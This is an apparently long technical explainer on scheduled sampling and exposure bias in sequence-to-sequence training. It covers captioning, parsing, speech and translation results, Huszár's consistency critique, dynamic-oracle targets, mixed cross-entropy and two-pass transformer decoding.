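The inverse sigmoid schedule is the hardest of the three to picture from its formula. With k = 100, at step 400, exp(400/100) is 54.6, so p is 1 − 100/(100 + 54.6), or about 35%. The table compares this schedule with a linear one (ε = 0.1, k = 1, c = 0.001) and an exponential one (k = 0.9985), using settings that make all three pass 50% at around the same step.

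| Training step | Linear | Exponential | Inverse sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 3% |
| 200 | 20% | 26% | 7% |
| 400 | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| 600 | 60% | 59% | 80% |
| 800 | 80% | 70% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 99.5% |

The exponential schedule shifts from gold tokens to the model's own predictions fastest at the start of training, when those predictions are worst. The inverse sigmoid schedule delays the shift and then makes it quickly, which fits the advice in the reply to reviewers to train on nearly all gold tokens for a while first.

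A real run lasts far more than 1,000 steps, and stretching the inverse sigmoid to fit is slightly awkward because k sets both the midpoint and the steepness. The schedule reaches 50% at step k × ln k and takes about 4.4 × k steps to climb from 10% to 90%. Putting the midpoint at step 100,000 requires a k of about 10,800, which fixes the length of the climb at about 47,000 steps. *RQ-Reg* (2026), a recommender-system method that still uses this recipe with a recurrent decoder, has separate settings for the midpoint and the steepness.

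Hal Daumé III, one of the creators of SEARN, complained in a blog post, *a dagger by any other name scheduled* (2016), that the exponential schedule was essentially DAgger's own and that the paper never compared its three schedules. Bengio and colleagues used the inverse sigmoid schedule for captions and parsing and the linear schedule for speech. Daumé wanted to know how much these two improved on the exponential schedule, which has a known theory behind it, but the published experiments don't show this.

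### Image captions

The first experiment used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. Bengio and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM with 512 units on 75,000 images and tested it on 5,000 others. BLEU-4, METEOR and CIDEr all measure overlap with the human captions, and BLEU-4 does so by comparing strings of up to four words.

| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
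|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Teacher forcing with dropout | 28.1 | 23.9 | 87.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled replacement by random words | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Always sampling (p = 1 throughout) | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |
| Ensemble of 10 teacher-forced models | 30.7 | 25.1 | 95.7 |
| Ensemble of 5 scheduled-sampling models | 32.3 | 25.4 | 98.7 |

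Scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4 by 1.8 points, which brought a single model level with an ensemble of ten models trained without it on that metric, but not on the other two. METEOR barely changed. Always sampling from the model during training made its results much worse, as the theory behind the schedule would predict.

A reviewer suggested the random-word run, which keeps the schedule but draws each replacement uniformly from the 8,857-word vocabulary, so the network's inputs include noise instead of its own likely mistakes. Bengio and colleagues found that this run gained 0.4 BLEU-4 points and 1.4 CIDEr points, compared with 1.8 and 2.6 for scheduled sampling, so noise alone accounts for part of the gain.

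The size of the gain depends on the schedule. As Bengio and colleagues made the schedule more aggressive, CIDEr rose from 89.5 to 90.0, 90.1, 90.7 and 92.1, then dropped to 89.6. The figure in the table is the highest of these, so some of the reported improvement may come from picking the best of several schedules on the same images. They kept every other setting at the value that worked best for teacher forcing, which if anything favours the baseline.

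They also tried flipping one coin per caption instead of one per word, and the results were as poor as with always sampling. They attribute this to consecutive errors amplifying one another in the first rounds of training, which is plausible. If the probability of using the model's word is 0.1 and a caption has ten words, both versions replace one word on average. Flipping per word scatters the replacements, so the chance that all ten words come from the model is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten when flipping per caption. Early in training, the words in an entirely model-written caption are nearly random, each drawn from a state already distorted by the earlier ones, and they have little to do with the gold targets.

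When a coin is flipped for each word, gold words regularly interrupt the model's errors. A run of replaced words lasts 1/(1 − p) words on average, which is 1.1 at p = 0.1 and 2 at p = 0.5. Long runs become common only near the end of the schedule, when the network can already write a decent caption. Bengio and colleagues told the reviewers that flipping one coin per sequence would need a different schedule, but they do not report one. The per-sequence version may therefore have failed partly because of tuning.

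The same system shared first place in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge with an entry from Microsoft Research. *Show and Tell*, the 2016 account of the system by Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, attributes a gain of up to 1.5 BLEU-4 points to scheduled sampling. Cutting the beam size from 20 partial captions to 3 gained more than 2 points. However, BLEU-4 is a questionable measure of caption quality. Human captions scored 21.7 and the tuned system 32.1, yet human judges rated only 27% of the system's captions as good as or better than a human one, compared with 64% for the human captions.

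MSCOCO captions are also short, averaging 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2, according to *CIDEr-R* (2021). In the two-state model, recovery makes little difference over so few tokens, so these scores are weak evidence of how scheduled sampling affects long outputs.

### Parsing

The second task was to turn a sentence into its grammatical tree, written as a sequence of brackets and labels. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases the model finds. Teacher forcing scored 86.54 and scheduled sampling scored 88.08. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, the scores were 87.0 and 88.68. Models trained by always sampling often produced sequences that were not valid trees.

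The gain from scheduled sampling is odd here, because there was little exposure bias to repair. A sentence usually has one correct tree, and the model's perplexity was about 1.1, compared with 7 for captions. A perplexity of 1.1 means the model gives the gold token a probability of about 0.91 on average. Even at p = 1, a trained parser that starts from a gold prefix would therefore draw a wrong token less than 10% of the time, so most replacements would leave the token unchanged.

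Overfitting is a good alternative explanation. The training set had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues say they cannot tell whether sampling helped with overfitting or with the mismatch between training and use. An earlier parser points towards overfitting. In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) trained a similar network on the same training set and tested it on the same development sentences. It scored 86.5 without dropout and 88.7 with it, which matches what the later parser scored with both dropout and scheduled sampling. The two parsers differ in other ways, including the number of layers, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Bengio and colleagues had tuned their dropout rate on a different task, and a better-tuned baseline might have reduced the gain from scheduled sampling.

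### Speech, where the training measure got worse

The largest gain came from speech recognition on TIMIT, a small collection of recordings of sentences read aloud. The network had to assign one of 180 sound labels to each frame, a short slice of audio. The sequences averaged 304 frames, by far the longest in the paper. Bengio and colleagues changed p linearly from a starting value to a final value over ten passes through the data, and averaged three training runs for each setting.

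| Training | p at start | p at end | Next-step error | Decoding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0 | 0 | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, mild | 0.1 | 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, stronger | 0.5 | 1 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, strongest | 0.75 | 1 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always sampling | 1 | 1 | 34.6% | 35.8% |

Next-step error is the share of wrong labels on gold prefixes, and decoding error is the share in free-running generation. The strongest schedule raised next-step error from 15.0% to 34.3% but cut decoding error from 46.0% to 34.5%. Anyone choosing between these models by their loss on gold prefixes would have picked the one with the highest decoding error.

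Much of this happens because a speech sound lasts for several frames, so the same label appears several times in a row. If every label lasted five frames, a rule that repeated the previous gold label would be right 80% of the time without using the audio. In free-running generation, the same rule would repeat its first guess until the end of the recording. Bengio and colleagues think teacher forcing pushed their network partway towards this rule, so that it relied too much on the earlier labels and too little on the sound.

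Researchers in imitation learning have met the same problem. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car that learns from recordings of a driver waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every action correctly except the one that starts the car, so on the road it never sets off. They cite earlier studies in which giving the learner more of the past improved its predictions on held-out recordings but made its behaviour worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call the general phenomenon causal misidentification. Control engineers also know a version of the problem. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare teacher forcing to fitting a model of a machine while its feedback loop is disconnected. The model can have small prediction errors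 and still be useless once the loop is closed.

Sampling during training makes the earlier labels less reliable, so the network has a reason to use the audio instead. Consistent with this, the always-sampling model had nearly the same error with gold labels (34.6%) as with its own (35.8%), so it can hardly have been using the earlier labels. The comparison is a little rough because Bengio and colleagues measured next-step error on the validation set and decoding error on the test set.

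The network avoided the effects of its earlier errors mainly by not depending on its earlier outputs, rather than by learning to recover after a mistake. It could do this because every frame came with fresh audio. A model writing an open-ended article has little besides the prompt and its own text to go on, so it mostly can't improve in the way that produced the biggest gain in the 2015 paper.

The speech experiments also suggest that sampling may not need to start at a low rate. The best schedule began by replacing 75% of the labels, and always sampling did almost as well, although it had failed completely on captioning and parsing. The models trained with sampling reached their best validation accuracy after about 9 passes through the data and then got worse, while those trained with teacher forcing took 14 passes to reach their best. Bengio and colleagues suspect that the missing gradient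 caused this.

Repeated frame labels can't fully explain the problem in speech, however. Bengio and colleagues expected attention models, which write out the sounds without repeating a label for every frame, to avoid it. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) describes an attention model that transcribes Google voice searches letter by letter. Replacing 10% of the letters from the start of training, with no schedule, lowered its word error rate from 16.2% to 14.1% on clean recordings and from 19.0% to 16.5% on noisy ones. The model still did poorly on utterances longer than most of those in its training data, mainly because it left words out.

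## Which word to predict after a replaced word

Scheduled sampling changes the words the model reads, but the word it has to predict next stays the same. Hal Daumé III shows why this is a problem in *a dagger by any other name scheduled*, using the training text "The little bird flew into the mailbox". Suppose the model predicts "bird" after "The", and the coin flip puts that word into the input in place of "little". The sensible next word is now "flew", but the third word of the training text is "bird", so the loss rewards the model for writing "The bird bird".

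In *Dynamic Oracle for Neural Machine Translation in Decoding Phase* (2017), Dou, Zhou and colleagues found the same repetition in a Chinese-to-English system. The reference had "border talks", but the model skipped "border" and wrote "talks", so the next gold word was "talks" again. The target can also be wrong when the model's output still lines up with the reference. In an example from *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017), the model wrongly predicts "dog", and scheduled sampling then raises the score of "purrs" as the next word.

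### What a perfect learner would learn

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, worked out what a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn from scheduled sampling. Texts of two tokens, x1 and x2, are enough to show the result. P is the true distribution and Q is the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over tokens drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and minimising the usual log loss minimises it.

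With probability 1 − p, the model reads the gold x1, and its targets follow P(x2|x1). With probability p, it reads a token that it drew itself. The gold x2 belongs with a gold x1 that the model hasn't seen, so after a replacement the targets simply follow P(x2), the overall frequency of second tokens. The full objective is

KL(P(x1)‖Q(x1)) + (1 − p) × E_P[KL(P(x2|x1)‖Q(x2|x1))] + p × E_Q[KL(P(x2)‖Q(x2|x1))]

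where E_P averages over gold first tokens and E_Q over the model's own. Suppose the model has already learned the right distribution for the first token, so that Q(x1) = P(x1). This is a fair assumption, because no gradient flows through the drawn token and only the first term therefore trains that prediction. The two averages then give each x1 the same weight. After any particular x1, a share 1 − p of the targets comes from P(x2|x1) and a share p from P(x2). Log loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture of targets it receives, so the optimum is

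Q(x2|x1) = (1 − p) P(x2|x1) + p P(x2)

This is the true distribution at p = 0, but at p = 1 the best model ignores the first token. Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a recurrent network towards using its state only to count its position in the sentence, disregarding the words. Such a network may recover well from its mistakes, but only because it doesn't use what it has written.

Scheduled sampling can cause errors even in a simple copying task. Let x1 be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let x2 always equal x1. A teacher-forced model with enough data copies correctly every time. Under scheduled sampling, the chance of a correct copy is (1 − p) + p/2, or 1 − p/2, which is 75% at p = 0.5. More data can't improve this, because the model is already at the optimum of its objective. At the same p, the model would get all ten pairs right in a text of ten unrelated pairs only 5.6%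 of the time. In terms of the two-state model, scheduled sampling has created a high error rate e in a task where the teacher-forced model had no errors to recover from.

Huszár analysed replacement by a sampled token and expected similar results when the model feeds itself its most probable token. The copying task suggests that using the most probable token mainly harms predictions for common tokens. Suppose x1 is 0 in 60% of texts, so that the most probable token is always 0. At p = 0.5, the model reads a 0 in 80% of training examples, and in a quarter of those the target is 1. It therefore learns to copy a 0 correctly only 75% of the time. It copies a 1 perfectly, because a 1 in the input always comes from the original text.

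### How far the objection reaches

If the objective is wrong, scheduled sampling's success in the 2015 captioning challenge needs another explanation. Huszár guesses that training stopped before it converged, which would make the improvement a coincidence produced by early stopping, random restarts, the structure of the model and the schedule. Early stopping fits the speech results of Bengio and colleagues, whose models got worse with longer training, since a faulty objective could also explain that decline. Coincidence is less convincing, because the method also helped with parsing and speech. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts Huszár's result but takes the gains as a sign that teacher forcing needs fixing. It also points out that short model-written stretches and a gradually rising p limit the bias in practice.

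The decoding rule can also hide the distortion. In the copying task, the correct copy remains the more probable token at every p below 1, so a greedy decoder would still copy perfectly. The same should be true of ordinary words. Suppose "York" follows "New" 60% of the time, while "the" makes up 5% of all words at that position and almost never follows "New". "York" then remains the most probable word until p exceeds about 92%, according to Huszár's formula. Caption and translation scores usually come from beam search, so they may not reflect a distortion that would appear under plain sampling.

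A source text or recording should reduce the damage as well. This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Huszár reports. With a source X, the optimum becomes

Q(x2|x1, X) = (1 − p) P(x2|x1, X) + p P(x2|X)

The distortion is therefore p times the difference between the prediction made from the source and the earlier word and the prediction made from the source alone. Suppose the best next word has a probability of 0.9 given both. In translation, its probability might still be 0.7 given only the source and the position, so at p = 0.5 the trained model assigns it 0.8. In open-ended text, its probability might be only 0.01 given the position alone, so the trained model assigns it about 0.46. Scheduled sampling should therefore do much less harm in translation or speech recognition than in open-ended writing.

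This only works if the source determines the word at that exact position. In the TIMIT experiments, every slice of audio had its own label, and always sampling did almost as well as the best schedule. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, trained a network to transcribe readings of the *Wall Street Journal* letter by letter. The word error rate was 10.6% with teacher forcing, but 35.6% when the network always read its own letters and still had to predict the gold ones. The recording also determines the sentence in this task, but once the network adds or drops a letter, the later gold letters are all off by one position.

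The same problem arises in translation, because a good translation may put the words in a different order. In *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019) used scheduled sampling to continue training recurrent translation models. With p fixed at 0.5, BLEU fell by at least 4 points on all three language pairs. The random predictions of an untrained network can't explain this drop, because the models were already trained. With a rising p, the scores barely changed (by −0.08 to +0.38 points). Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs its schedule. But their schedule reaches 50% only at around the 23rd checkpoint, so a rising p may have done less harm partly because it replaced fewer words.

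Yang, Visvanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles*, measured more directly how much the wrong target lowers the score. They took the beginnings of translations at different stages of training and completed each one both by copying the rest of the reference and by searching for the words that gave the highest BLEU. After two passes through the data, copying scored 72.10 and the search, with a beam of 20, scored 4.84 points higher. After 21 passes, copying scored 86.42 and the search scored only 0.38 points higher. The problem therefore shrinks as the model's own text gets closer to the reference.

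BLEU penalizes this fault only slightly, though. In another of their examples, the model leaves out "the", and the gold continuation leads to "conference paper by by midnight". That sentence scores 36.9, and the version without the extra "by" scores 37.7.

### Overcorrection and better replacement words

The target word can be wrong even when the model's word was a good choice. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, call this overcorrection. In their example, the reference translation is "We should comply with the rule." If the model writes "abide" instead of "comply", the next word should be "by", but the target is still "with", so the loss trains the model to write "abide with the rule".

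Zhang and colleagues leave the target as it is and choose the replacement words more carefully. They call a replacement an oracle word and select it in one of two ways. The word oracle is the model's top prediction for that position, usually after they have added random noise to the scores. Each word in the vocabulary gets its own noise value,

−log(−log u)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This is called Gumbel noise. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "a" 0.3, whose logarithms are −0.92 and −1.20. If u is 0.3 for "the" and 0.6 for "a", the noise is −0.19 and 0.67, the totals are −1.11 and −0.53, and "a" wins.

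Over many draws, each word wins in proportion to its probability. Zhang and colleagues also divide the totals by a temperature of 0.5, but this doesn't change which word comes first. The word oracle with noise is therefore the same as the original scheduled sampling with sampled words, and without noise it is the same as the original with the most probable words. This agrees with their results on a recurrent network, where the word oracle without noise and their implementation of scheduled sampling both scored 38.94.

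The sentence oracle is the new part, and it works as follows:

1. Translate the training sentence with beam search, keeping the three best candidates.
2. Force every candidate to have as many words as the reference. If the end-of-sentence marker comes first in the ranking too early, take the second-ranked word instead. Once the candidate has the right number of words, add the marker whatever its rank.
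3. Score the candidates against the reference with BLEU and keep the best one.
4. At each position, feed the model the gold word with probability 1 − p and otherwise the word in the same position of the best candidate.

The forced length is necessary because the training input mixes two sentences position by position, but it doesn't guarantee that the words line up. "Yesterday we met" and "we met yesterday" are both three words long, yet no word is in the same position. Choosing by BLEU helps more, since a candidate that shares long strings with the reference is more often compatible with the gold targets. The sentence oracle makes overcorrection less common but doesn't eliminate it, because if the best candidate contains "abide", the target after it is still "with".

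On Chinese-to-English translation, a transformer scored an average of 47.21 BLEU with teacher forcing, 47.75 with the word oracle and 48.72 with the sentence oracle. The recurrent network's score rose from 37.73 to 39.50 with the noisy word oracle and 40.09 with the noisy sentence oracle. Without the noise, both oracles scored about half a point lower. On English-to-German translation, a transformer scored 27.34 with teacher forcing, 28.05 with ordinary scheduled sampling and 28.65 with the full method. Ordinary scheduled sampling, which Huszár had shown to be inconsistent, accounted for more than half of that gain. Zhang and colleagues also report gains for source sentences of every length.

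It is hard to say how much ordinary scheduled sampling helps translation. Zhang and colleagues gained 1.2 points from it on their recurrent network, whereas Dou and colleagues gained only about 0.3 using the same collection of 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their improvement comes mainly from reducing exposure bias. As evidence, they report that the new model gave 65% of the gold words in 1,000 training sentences a higher probability than the baseline did. A model that was better for some other reason might do the same. They also observed that the teacher-forced network reached its best validation score after seven passes, though its training loss kept falling, which suggests overfitting. Part of the benefit may therefore come from regularisation, as Schmidt argued for these methods in general.

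### Teaching a different word

The more direct remedy is to change the target with a dynamic oracle, a term from parsing research. Given what the model has written so far, the oracle finds the completion that would score best against the reference and uses the first word of that completion as the target. It plays the same role as the expert in DAgger, with the reference and a scoring rule in place of a human.

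Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, allows an exact solution. Sabour and colleagues illustrate it with a network that should write "SUNDAY" and has so far written "SA". They compare "SA" with every possible beginning of the reference:

| Beginning of the reference | Edits from "SA" | Next letter in the reference |
|---|---|---|
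| (nothing) | 2 | S |
| S | 1 | U |
| SU | 1 | N |
| SUN | 2 | D |
| SUND | 3 | A |
| SUNDA | 3 | Y |

Two beginnings of the reference are one edit away from the network's output. If the A is an extra letter, the network should write U next, and if the A replaces the U, it should write N. Both choices lead to the same total number of errors, so each gets a target probability of one half. Scheduled sampling would accept only N, the third letter of the reference. Sabour and colleagues call their method optimal completion distillation. It always trains the network on its own output, with no reference inputs and no schedule, and the extra calculation usually takes negligible time.

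Their comparison on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings is the clearest test of how much the target matters, because several of the runs differ in little besides the target.

| Letters the network reads in training | Target | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold letter | 10.6% |
| Mixed, p rising from 0 to 0.55 | Gold letter | 10.2% |
| Mixed, p rising from 0 to 1 | Gold letter | 11.7% |
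| Its own throughout | Gold letter | 35.6% |
| Its own throughout | One best letter, chosen to give the shortest text | 12.7% |
| Its own throughout | One best letter, chosen to match the number of words | 10.2% |
| Its own throughout | All the best letters equally | 9.3% |

With suitable targets, a network can learn entirely from its own output, and it then does better than with teacher forcing or a tuned schedule. Choosing a single best letter as the target loses most or all of this advantage. On LibriSpeech, a larger collection of recordings, the new method lowered the word error rate from 5.7% to 4.5% on clean speech and from 15.4% to 13.3% on harder speech.

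A recording has essentially one correct transcript, however, and edit distance suits that task well. A sentence can have many correct translations, and BLEU depends on counts over the whole text, so finding the best completion exactly would take far too long. One of Ranzato's co-authors commented under Daumé's post that they had tried a dynamic oracle for BLEU and left it out of their paper because it worked badly. The best-scoring completions were often ungrammatical. If the model had missed a common word such as "the", the oracle kept proposing it, which distorted the mix of target words and made it hard for training to converge.

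Dou and colleagues use another model to choose the next target word instead of searching for the highest BLEU. After the model's own word has entered the input, one version picks the word from the reference that is most likely to come next according to a language model. The other version uses a translation model they had already trained and picks from the whole vocabulary, so it resembles using a teacher model to label the learner's own text. In the example with the skipped "border", both versions pick "between" instead of a second "talks".

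The published averages, which include the development set, are 32.03 BLEU for the baseline, 32.26 for scheduled sampling, 32.71 with the language model and 33.09 with the translation model. On the three test sets alone, the averages are 31.53, 31.86, 32.10 and 32.58, so the best version gains about one point over the baseline. The paper is not quite clear about the mechanism. The proposed word is an input in the pseudocode, and the training target is described as dynamic in the conclusion, but the paper doesn't include a formula for the changed loss.

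In 2024, Yang and colleagues returned to searching for the best score. Their oracle builds completions from words in the reference, a few words at a time, and keeps those with the highest BLEU or ROUGE. They fine-tuned BART, a pre-trained transformer, to summarise news articles, feeding it its own predictions 25% of the time. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, was 19.59 with teacher forcing, 20.02 with scheduled sampling and 20.79 with the oracle. Yang and colleagues call the oracle's advantage over scheduled sampling statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.055 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

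The oracle also helped with marking names in text, where the best next tag can be computed exactly. If the model starts a place name one word too early, the gold tag for the next word still marks the start of a name, and following it would split the place in two. The oracle instead trains the model to continue the name it has already started. On a collection of tweets, the F1 score was 47.52 with teacher forcing, 48.91 with scheduled sampling and 49.40 with the oracle.

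The oracle failed in Slovenian-to-English translation. A transformer that had reached 11.67 BLEU after 167 passes of teacher forcing scored between 11.16 and 11.44 after five more passes with the oracle. Yang and colleagues suspect that they started using it too late and searched too narrowly, which fits their finding that the oracle's completions soon become hardly better than the reference's. They also note that the oracle worked when they fine-tuned pre-trained models and failed on the one model they trained from scratch. Training with the BLEU oracle also takes about six times as long as teacher forcing.

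Another way to judge a target word is to complete the sentence after it and score the result. In *SEARNN*, Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2017) adapted SEARN to recurrent networks. At each position they tried 25 candidate words instead of the whole vocabulary, completed the sentence after each one, and gave a higher target probability to the words that led to better BLEU. German-to-English translation improved from 24.8 to 26.8 BLEU, or from 27.4 to 28.2 with dropout. The prefixes in this experiment came from the reference translations, so the gain came from better targets and not from practice at continuing the model's own text. Training on the model's own prefixes had worked poorly, and so had scheduled sampling, even with a schedule that its inventors had recommended.

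Spelling correction gave the opposite result. On the easier version of the task, ordinary training left 19.3% of characters wrong, the new targets with gold prefixes left 19.5%, and the same targets with the model's own prefixes left 17.7%. Leblond and colleagues suggest that their rule for completing a translation may have been too weak to give a useful signal after a poor start. Together with the speech results, this suggests that training on the model's own output works when a good next token is easy to identify, which it often isn't in translation.

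Xu and colleagues dispense with fixed positions. Their model writes a whole translation of its own, and their loss then asks how well each gold word fits somewhere in it:

P = Π_t Σ_j a_tj × p(y_t | ỹ_1, …, ỹ_{j−1}, X)

Here ỹ is the model's translation, and the weight a_tj measures how well gold word t matches position j. In Daumé's example, "flew" is the fourth gold word but could get most of its weight at the third position of "The bird flew". The full training loss is the ordinary teacher-forcing loss plus this term. The method needs no schedule, and it raised BLEU by 0.5 to 1.0 points on the same three language pairs where scheduled sampling had no reliable effect. The gains were larger with small beams, which give fewer chances to recover from an early mistake, so reduced exposure bias is a reasonable explanation.

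Xu and colleagues also let the gradient flow through the sampled words, but this can't explain the improvement on its own. When they tested a similar technique from *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, which keeps the targets in their original positions, it did no better than ordinary scheduled sampling. *Soft Alignment Objectives for Robust Adaptation of Language Generation* (2022) extends alignment to the whole vocabulary by giving every token a target value based on how well it aligns with the reference, so any prefix the model writes can have a target.

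### Mixed cross entropy

Li and Lu (2021), in *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation*, keep the gold target but add another one beside it. The transformer first runs on the gold text, and they note its most probable word at each position, ŷ_t. It then runs on a mixture of gold words and its own predictions, with the loss

L = −Σ [(1 − α) log p(y_t | mixed prefix, X) + α log p(ŷ_t | mixed prefix, X)]

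The weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 during training, so the model's own choice eventually counts as much as the gold word. If the two words are the same, the loss is the usual one. Li and Lu expect that a trained model's wrong predictions will quite often be synonyms of the gold word, and in those cases the loss no longer penalizes a good alternative. The extra target also encourages the model to predict the same word whether it reads gold text or the mixture.

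They also tried the loss with teacher forcing, where the prefix is entirely gold. The BLEU scores below are for the best single checkpoint of each transformer, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Romanian–English | Russian–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 31.42 | 30.24 | 26.91 |
| Teacher forcing, mixed loss | 32.02 | 30.74 | 27.28 |
| Scheduled sampling | 31.72 | 30.63 | 27.29 |
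| Scheduled sampling, mixed loss | 32.53 | 31.23 | 27.57 |

The mixed loss improves teacher forcing by 0.37 to 0.60 points and scheduled sampling by 0.28 to 0.81 points. Most of the gain probably has little to do with exposure bias, since the loss helps nearly as much under teacher forcing, where the model never receives its own predictions as input.

The added target also doesn't fix the mismatch in "abide with the rule". It comes from the gold prefix, so after "abide" it is whatever the model would have written after "comply", presumably "with". Li and Lu also tested taking the added target from the mixed prefix, which could have supplied "by". With the noisy word oracle choosing the inputs, this scored 33.84 on the Romanian–English validation set, compared with 33.82 for the ordinary loss and 34.51 for their own version. It helped on the other two language pairs, but less than their version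 did.

Noise again accounts for a good part of the improvement. In another control, Li and Lu used a random word as the extra target whenever the model's first choice was wrong. Used with ordinary scheduled sampling, the random target raised the score on the same validation set from 32.66 to 33.26, about 60% of the way to the 33.64 they got with the model's own choice.

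## Two-pass and multi-pass decoding for transformers

A transformer normally trains on every position of a text in a single parallel pass, with a mask that stops each position from using later tokens. This requires the whole input to exist beforehand. Token-by-token sampling rules it out, because if the third token may be the model's own prediction, the model must finish predicting it before it can predict the fourth. A 500-token text then takes 500 sequential steps, and most of the hardware sits idle.

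Duckworth and colleagues compared training speeds on a small transformer of about one million parameters, which wrote replies of up to 512 tokens in task-oriented conversations. Teacher forcing ran at 47 training steps a second and token-by-token scheduled sampling ran at 0.13, so 10,000 steps would take three and a half minutes with teacher forcing and more than 21 hours with sampling. They considered token-by-token sampling infeasible for their larger models.

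They avoided this problem, as did Mihaylova and Martins (2019) in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*. Because an ordinary teacher-forced pass already produces a prediction at every position, both groups take the replacement words from that pass, mix them into the gold text, and train on the mixture in another parallel pass. With one extra pass, the small dialogue model ran at 35 steps a second.

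### A trace of two-pass decoding

Both passes use the same decoder with the same parameters. In translation, a separate encoder reads the source sentence X, and it stays as it was. The procedure for one training example is:

```
# first pass: ordinary teacher forcing
scores = decoder(X, inputs: start, y_1, ..., y_(T-1))

# mixing, at all positions at once
for t = 1 to T-1:
    guess_t = prediction taken from scores_t
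    mixed_t = guess_t with probability p, otherwise y_t

# second pass: the one that supplies the loss
output = decoder(X, inputs: start, mixed_1, ..., mixed_(T-1))
loss = -(sum over t of log output_t(y_t))
update the parameters
```

Here is one possible run on "I took a long walk", with invented predictions:

| Position | First pass reads | Prediction | Coin flip | Second pass receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
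| 1 | (start) | We | keep gold | I |
| 2 | I | took | replace | took |
| 3 | I took | the | replace | the |
| 4 | I took a | break | replace | break |
| 5 | I took a long | time | none | nothing, as this is the last word |

The second pass therefore reads "I took the break" and has to predict "long" after "I took the" and "walk" after "I took the break", so the method keeps the mismatched targets of the original. Coin flips selected three words for replacement, but only two changed because the model had already guessed "took" correctly. The model would probably never write "I took the break" by itself, because it chose "break" to follow "I took a" and might have chosen "train" after "I took the".

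Generation doesn't change. The finished model writes one token after another in the usual way, with no second pass.

### Feeding in words or mixtures of words

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. Training can therefore feed the second pass something that is not a word at all, such as an average of several embeddings. If s_w is the model's raw score for word w and e(w) is the embedding of that word, one such mixture is

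Σ_w e(w) × exp(α s_w) / Σ_v exp(α s_v)

At α = 1, each word is weighted by its probability. A higher α shifts weight toward the most probable words. If "the" has a probability of 0.4, "a" has 0.3 and no other word has more than 0.1, then at α = 10 the mixture is about 95% "the" and 5% "a". Adding the Gumbel noise described earlier to the scores turns the same formula into a soft version of sampling, in which a different word can dominate each time.

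The formula comes from *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, where Kartik Goyal and two co-authors aimed to supply the gradient missing from the original method. In their example, the model writes "dog" where the reference, "The cat purrs", has "cat". If the next input is a mixture of mostly "dog" and slightly "cat", a small change in the scores changes that input slightly, so training can trace the loss at the third word back to the choice of the second.

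This worked fairly well on a small recurrent network. German-to-English translation scored 19.11 BLEU with teacher forcing, 19.69 or 19.85 with ordinary scheduled sampling, and 20.60 with the best soft version. For marking names in German text, the F1 scores were 53.32, 54.83 and 56.33, in the same order. Goyal and his co-authors picked the schedule, the α and the random restart on validation data. Training speed was about the same as before.

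Mihaylova and Martins tried these mixtures on a six-layer transformer, along with two others. One is a weighted average of the five top-scoring words. The other uses sparsemax, a relative of the usual softmax that can give unlikely words a weight of exactly zero. They ran some of the mixtures twice, once updating the model through the second pass only and once letting the gradient flow back through the first pass too. These are the test scores in BLEU:

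| Replacement fed to the second pass | German–English | Same, gradient through both passes | Japanese–English | Same, gradient through both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (teacher forcing) | 29.62 | – | 19.46 | – |
| Single top word | 20.57 | – | 15.13 | – |
| Mix of top five words | 29.42 | – | 20.24 | – |
| Softmax mix, α = 1 | 29.32 | 27.60 | 20.03 | 17.93 |
| Softmax mix, α = 10 | 29.25 | 23.29 | 19.67 | 16.02 |
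| Gumbel mix, α = 1 | 29.48 | 25.71 | 20.21 | 18.76 |
| Gumbel mix, α = 10 | 29.58 | 10.62 | 20.87 | 17.09 |
| Sparsemax mix | 29.28 | 20.15 | 20.15 | 16.23 |

No method tested beat teacher forcing on the German–English test set. On Japanese–English, every mixture beat it when the gradient stopped at the second pass, by up to 1.41 points. That largest gain overstates the method's benefit, because it came from the Gumbel mix with α = 10, which would not have been chosen by validation score. It scored 17.94 on the validation set, just below teacher forcing at 18.00. The mixture with the best validation score, the average of the top five words, beat teacher forcing by 0.78 points on the test set.

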